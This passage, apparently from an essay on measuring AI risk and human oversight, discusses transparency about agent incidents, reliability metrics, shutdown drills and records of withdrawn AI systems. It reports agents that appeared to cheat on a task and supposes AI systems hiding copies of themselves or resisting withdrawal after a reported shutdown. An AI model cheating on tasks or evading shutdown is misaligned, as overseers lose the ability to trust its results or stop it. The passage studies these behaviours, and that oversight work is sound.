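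Companies would also have to publish the details. A week after the Hugging Face attack became public, Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, urged OpenAI to share far more of them "so we can learn from it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Google's account of how its agents built an operating system for $917 has similar gaps. Google said the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, so its team added safeguards and tried again. But Kapoor and Narayanan found that Google hadn't released the code or logs, or made clear how many attempts it took. Without that information, outsiders can't work out how often the agents cheat.

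An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether its failures are predictable, which matters for control. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time might always fail at the same tenth of its tasks, which people could then do themselves, or it might fail at any task without warning. Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, in a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

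**Dependence on people.** Economic statistics can only partly show how much people are still needed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows indicators, based on the work of the economist William Nordhaus, that could show whether machines are taking over as the source of growth. Some are hard to interpret because, like the ratio of capital to output, they could move either way. None of them would show who can still overrule a machine.

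Companies could find out more directly with drills. A firm might switch off its AI for a day and record which work stopped, or ask managers to reverse a sample of its decisions and count how many they could. If the share they could reverse fell year after year while profits rose, that would support the pathway view and count against the normal-technology view. Usage figures can't replace these drills, because a company may use AI for everything and still be able to manage without it.

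Public records of AI systems that companies have withdrawn would be especially useful, because the views predict different reasons for delay. Each record would need the date the company learned of the harm, the date the last copy stopped running, the cost of the withdrawal and the reason for any delay. If the company delayed because it would lose customers, that would fit the identity view. If it delayed because it could no longer run the business without the system, that would fit the pathway view. If the delay came from the system hiding copies of itself or resisting, that would fit the separate-danger view.

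OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot quickly, but a copy of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack kept running after the company reported shutting down the whole model family. Good records would show whether somebody forgot that copy, kept it on purpose, or failed to find it because an agent had hidden it.
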